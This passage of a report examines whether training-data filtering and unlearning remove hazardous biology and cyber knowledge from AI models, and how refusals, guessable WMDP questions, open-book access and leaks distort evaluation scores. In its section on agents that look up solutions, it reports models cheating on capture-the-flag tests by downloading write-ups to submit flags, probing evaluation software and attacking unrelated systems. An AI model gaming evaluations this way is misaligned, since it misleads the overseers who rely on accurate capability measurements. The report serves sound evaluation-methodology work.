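In the paper's example, a developer wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, a user can describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big", "striped" or "cat", but the model needs the first two to understand zebras.

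The argument is strongest for ideas that someone can define in a sentence using ordinary concepts. It is weaker for measured details, such as the cooling schedule of a pottery glaze, because the user has to find them before putting them in a prompt. But the user could find them in a derivative text, even one the developer had kept out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had the same weakness when given a relevant passage.

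For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen what users ask and what models answer. They expect screening to be imperfect, since whether a question is harmless can depend on its context. Screening also requires the developer to control how people use the model, so it does not work for open-weight releases.

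## What biology and cyber evaluations can show

Developers who have filtered a model's training data, or tried to make a model unlearn something, usually test whether it worked. A low score on a test of hazardous biology could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the evaluators didn't bring out its best performance. A high score shows that the model can answer the questions, but not which texts it learned from.

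### Reasons for a low score

Refusals can hide how much a model knows. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested it on free-response questions about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The release version scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and to make better use of a web browser, it scored higher than the experts.

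Evaluators often deal with refusals by leaving the refused questions out of the score. Let ρ be the share of questions a model refuses and a its accuracy on the rest. If it had answered everything, its accuracy T would have been somewhere in the range

(1 − ρ)a ≤ T ≤ (1 − ρ)a + ρ

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35% of its questions about dangerous human pathogens. If a model refused that many and got 70% of the others right, its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the same questions, so its high score on the rest is very weak evidence of its accuracy on the whole test.

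A model may refuse a task and still answer it. In the same assessment, an early version of GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then submitted a partly correct answer. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned some marks. Evaluators who exclude all runs with refusals would lose this evidence.

How often a model refuses also depends on the safeguards around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several variants of one model on a task about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of requests and an updated one refused all of them. Variants with the full public safeguards also refused every request. A variant with no biology safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%, a result that testing the public version would not have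 shown.

Outside testers regularly have trouble telling refusal from ignorance. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a low biology score at that time would not have shown that the model lacked the knowledge. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the same question could get different answers on different accounts.

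A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to refusal or the subject of the test. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, but its scores barely improved. The model had never refused these challenges, and most of its failures came from problems such as wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with its tools and giving up too early. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

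### Guessable questions in WMDP-Bio

Most of the filtering and unlearning results on hazardous biology rely on WMDP, a set of questions that tests proxy knowledge. This is knowledge that leads up to dangerous facts, is close to them or forms part of them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and consultants wrote the 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed sensitive.

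Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. They are more careful about high scores, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence.

They also tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy works. But the private questions came from the same writing process, so a shortcut that works on the public questions may well work on them too.

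One such shortcut is to always choose the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that this gets 46% of the questions right in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark. Their unfiltered model scored about 50%, only a few points higher than a rule that requires no knowledge of biology.

A shortcut like this makes small differences hard to interpret. If a model picks the longest answer on a share h of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is

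0.25 + (0.46 − 0.25)h = 0.25 + 0.21h

In Anthropic's filtering experiment, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by 2.9 percentage points on WMDP questions. A difference of 0.14 in h would produce the same gap if answer length is as useful a clue in those questions. Filtering is the more likely explanation, but the raw scores can't rule out a change in guessing habits.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions. For one version, they discarded every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. This removed about a third of the questions and left 868. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273. Some of the discarded questions may have been sound, though, because a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the one true statement among four without seeing the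 question.

The other version is the fill-in test of 1,076 questions, in which the model can't compare the options. For each possible answer of L tokens, the researchers calculated the average log probability per token,

score = (1/L) Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

and counted the model as right if the correct answer had the highest score. Dividing by L stops the total from depending simply on how long an answer is. They dropped questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

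The two versions sometimes gave different results. In one attack, the researchers altered the filtered models' internal activity, using changes tuned on 32 other questions. Scores rose on the multiple-choice version but not on the one without options. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice tests. So evaluators shouldn't assume that a higher score after strong elicitation reveals hidden knowledge.

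### Giving the model the text

Many people now use models that can search the web, so a model may not need to learn a fact in training to use it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked it for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

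The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking, the safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful text, often did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. But circuit breaking also failed when the researchers combined the abstract with fine-tuning on the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues say that a person with the same search tool could read the abstract directly, so the model would add little. This is reasonable for their test, which they designed so that anyone could find the answer in the abstract. It's less convincing when the useful passage is deep in a long paper, or when the reader needs to combine several papers and doesn't understand them. SecureBio's experts saw GPT-5.5 gather complicated stem-cell protocols from the literature and turn them into clear steps with troubleshooting tips, which a beginner with a search engine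 would find much harder.

Measuring what the model adds would require comparing people who have only a search engine with people who also have the model. For questions about laboratory work, some of them would have to do that work in a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) say in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that such physical trials are probably needed to answer the strongest sceptics, but they are expensive and may still miss obstacles an attacker would face.

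A model trained on filtered data can still use the sensitive texts if they appear in its prompt, and this weakness could be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and then giving trusted users access to a database of the sensitive texts.

### Tacit knowledge and the Virology Capabilities Test

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A baker, for example, may not be able to explain exactly how dough should feel. Ho and Berg distinguish physical tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, from other kinds. A written test can cover some of the other kinds, such as working out what probably went wrong in an experiment, but it can't show whether someone has the manual skill.

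SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this kind of practical knowledge. Most of its 322 questions are about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and many include images. The test leaves out openly hazardous material. SecureBio wanted questions whose answers people couldn't find online, and according to Ho and Berg, virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

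The VCT is also harder to guess than WMDP because the test-taker has to select every correct statement. With five statements that could each be true or false, a random guesser would get one question in 32 right.

SecureBio's assessments show how quickly scores rose in 2026. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*:

| Test-taker | VCT score | Conditions |
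|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.6% | SecureBio's current baseline |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | Pre-release version, no refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | Without the Codex agent software |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 58% | Inferred from its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | Biology classifiers off, refused questions left out |

GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took the test, although experts often answered only some of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version that SecureBio made more resistant to shortcuts, so clues in the wording probably don't explain much of its result. It improved slightly on the human-pathogen test but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

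Published VCT scores don't all cover the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a result only for questions without images, which leaves 107 of the 279 questions it counts in the full test. That score isn't comparable with SecureBio's scores on the full set.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz. But they think low scores on such tests are reassuring while high scores are highly ambiguous, because a test leaves out so much of the real work. The Beam report likewise describes the VCT as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

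The VCT can't show where a model learned its answers. An answer that an expert can't find online may still be somewhere in the trillions of tokens of training text. The model may have learned it from a thesis or an old forum thread, or inferred it from textbook biology. To tell these apart, researchers would need to search the training data or train another model without those texts.

### Papers or troubleshooting guides?

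The evidence on where practical know-how is written down is indirect. If it is mostly in research papers, removing the papers could take a lot of it away, but if people mainly share it in forums and troubleshooting guides, provenance filtering aimed at journals would miss it.

Papers leave out much of what happens in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built the test because charts and images chosen for papers may not include the failed experiments and ambiguous results that scientists deal with every day. A model trained only on papers might therefore recognize a successful experiment but handle failed or ambiguous ones poorly.

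Two of OpenAI's earlier tests offer a rough comparison between published and unpublished procedures. In ProtocolQA, models have to identify what went wrong in public protocols with errors added. TroubleshootingBench uses 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were either not online or different in several steps from anything published. If the main obstacle were a lack of published text, models should have done much better relative to experts on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench.

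But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored below the expert standard on both. ProtocolQA was also the only one of four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Finding a mistake in a procedure may depend more on reasoning than on having read that procedure. The comparison is loose because the tests use different questions and experts, and because OpenAI blocked some protocol websites while models took ProtocolQA.

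Some know-how may not be in any text. Wallace and colleagues used another test with questions that might require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. No filter can remove unwritten knowledge, but a model may still be able to infer it.

Tests on unpublished work give some idea of how far such inference can go. SecureBio's experts gave GPT-5.5 the samples and aim of a research project, and most of the experiments it proposed matched those in a later study that had not been published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a more systematic test, in which seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results and the model had to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. If the results were private, the model couldn't have learned them from any paper, summary or forum post.

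With 21 results, though, the standard error of a yes-or-no score near 50% is about 11 percentage points, so only a large advantage over guessing would be convincing. Predicting a result is also different from knowing how to make the experiment work.

A better experiment would be to train one large model without research papers and another without forums and troubleshooting guides, then give both a test like the VCT. None of the retraining experiments described earlier did this.

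### Security texts and programming skill

Cybersecurity work routinely produces derivative texts. When a researcher reports a flaw in a program, the vendor usually publishes a fix and an advisory that explains the problem. Databases, news sites and tutorials repeat the explanation so that others can protect themselves. An advisory is a derivative text if it restates an earlier report, but it's the primary source if it's the first written description of the flaw.

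Write-ups from hacking competitions are another large group. In a capture-the-flag challenge, players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Many of them then publish an explanation of how they did it.

A content filter could find many texts about hacking by their vocabulary. Removing the skill they teach would be much harder, because a lot of it is ordinary programming. The cyber questions in WMDP test whether a model can read source code, low-level machine instructions and network data, which programmers also read to find harmless bugs. Someone who understands how a program should handle its memory already knows much of what they need to spot memory errors.

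Recent models can find flaws that no advisory describes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack on it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models solved a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in.

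There were no texts about those particular flaws, so deleting such texts could not have prevented this. But the models had presumably read many accounts of other flaws and may have learned general methods from them. Yoon and colleagues would call this a derived capability. Measuring how much these accounts contributed would require a model of similar ability trained without them.

Evaluators can measure how much a description helps an agent by testing the agent on the same target with and without it. Withholding the description offers some protection if the agent succeeds only with it, but if the agent does nearly as well without it, the agent's skill matters more than the description. In Wallace and colleagues' simulated networks, gpt-oss and o3 solved nothing without hints. The AISI result suggests that newer models depend less on such help, but the networks were different, so comparing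 the two results doesn't show how much models improved.

Even when a description matters, removing it from training data may achieve little, because an agent with a browser can read the advisory during the attack. Vendors can't keep advisories secret, because customers need to read them to learn what to fix.

### Agents that look up the solution

Public write-ups can also spoil the tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its records of past evaluations for cheating. CAISI found that some models had looked up walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag challenges online.

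On Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks, NIST lists three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, found the flag in it and submitted it. CAISI found no cases for the other models it checked. These are few cases, but each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

The effect can be larger on other tests. NIST cites work by the company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers during testing. When Scale AI blocked a website hosting many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

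In a 2026 study of capture-the-flag tests, AISI found that every model it tested cheated. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates cover more than looking up solutions, because AISI's definition of cheating also includes attacking unrelated systems and probing the evaluation software, according to CyberScoop. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

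Wallace and colleagues tried to stop the model from cheating by looking up solutions online. They had o3 list every website with a write-up or the source code for each challenge, repeated the search a few times and blocked all the sites. They also blocked pages containing the flag and, in most cases, pages containing the challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser. Legitimate browsing rarely helped either. After training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%.

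A model may remember a write-up of an old competition challenge from its training data, even if evaluators block the website during the test. A correct answer could therefore come from skill, memory or a search. Solving a new challenge that nobody has written about is better evidence of skill. For older ones, evaluators can change the details and see whether the model still succeeds.

### Trying to reduce cyber ability selectively

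Researchers have had some success removing proxy knowledge about hacking, but have also removed useful knowledge. Li and colleagues' unlearning method reduced the WMDP cyber score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the same as guessing. The model kept most of its general computer science knowledge but lost much of its introductory computer security knowledge. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar loss with two of their three unlearning methods when they used generated textbooks about cybersecurity.

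Those scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the models became worse at breaking into computer systems. A programmer who forgets the names of attack tools might still find a flaw by reading the code. To claim that only a model's attack ability declined, a developer would need to show that it got worse at realistic attacks but not at ordinary programming or defending systems.

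OpenAI's public account of GPT-6 Astra describes restrictions on the model's use, not a reduction of this kind. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse. When AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, the model succeeded on the simulated network, which shows that it still had a strong cyber ability.

Restricting use may suit cybersecurity better than removing knowledge, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Li and colleagues propose giving most users an unlearned model and approved security professionals the original, similar to the two versions of a model suggested for biology.

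### What to report before calling a model ignorant

An evaluator who claims that a model lacks some knowledge should give readers enough information to rule out the other explanations for a low score. The most important details are:

- **The version tested.** This includes the safeguards, the tools and the type of account. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received.
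- **Refusals.** The report should give the refusal rate and count refusals separately from wrong answers. METR asked OpenAI to do this for gpt-oss, and OpenAI responded with results from a version trained only to stop refusing.
- **Elicitation.** Readers need to know how many attempts the model had, whether it saw solved examples and whether evaluators trained it further. A matched model that does have the knowledge should get the same treatment. If that model also fails, the test may simply be too hard.
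- **Guessing.** For multiple-choice tests, evaluators should report how well simple rules such as picking the longest answer would do, and how the model does without the options.
- **Access to texts.** Closed-book and open-book results belong in separate columns. For agents, the report should list which websites were blocked. NIST also encourages evaluators to explain how they reviewed the records of each run, because spot checks can miss rare cheating.
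- **Leaks.** SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do better on the ones it has shared. It also puts unusual marker text into its tests, which helps to reveal copies that have become public.

Evaluators should also say how much knowledge their test could have missed. Suppose a model scores 25% on 1,076 four-option questions. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 27.2%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it could know the answers to about 3% of the questions, or roughly 30. If only 50 questions cover the technique that worries the developer, the model could know the answers to about 13% of them by the same calculation.
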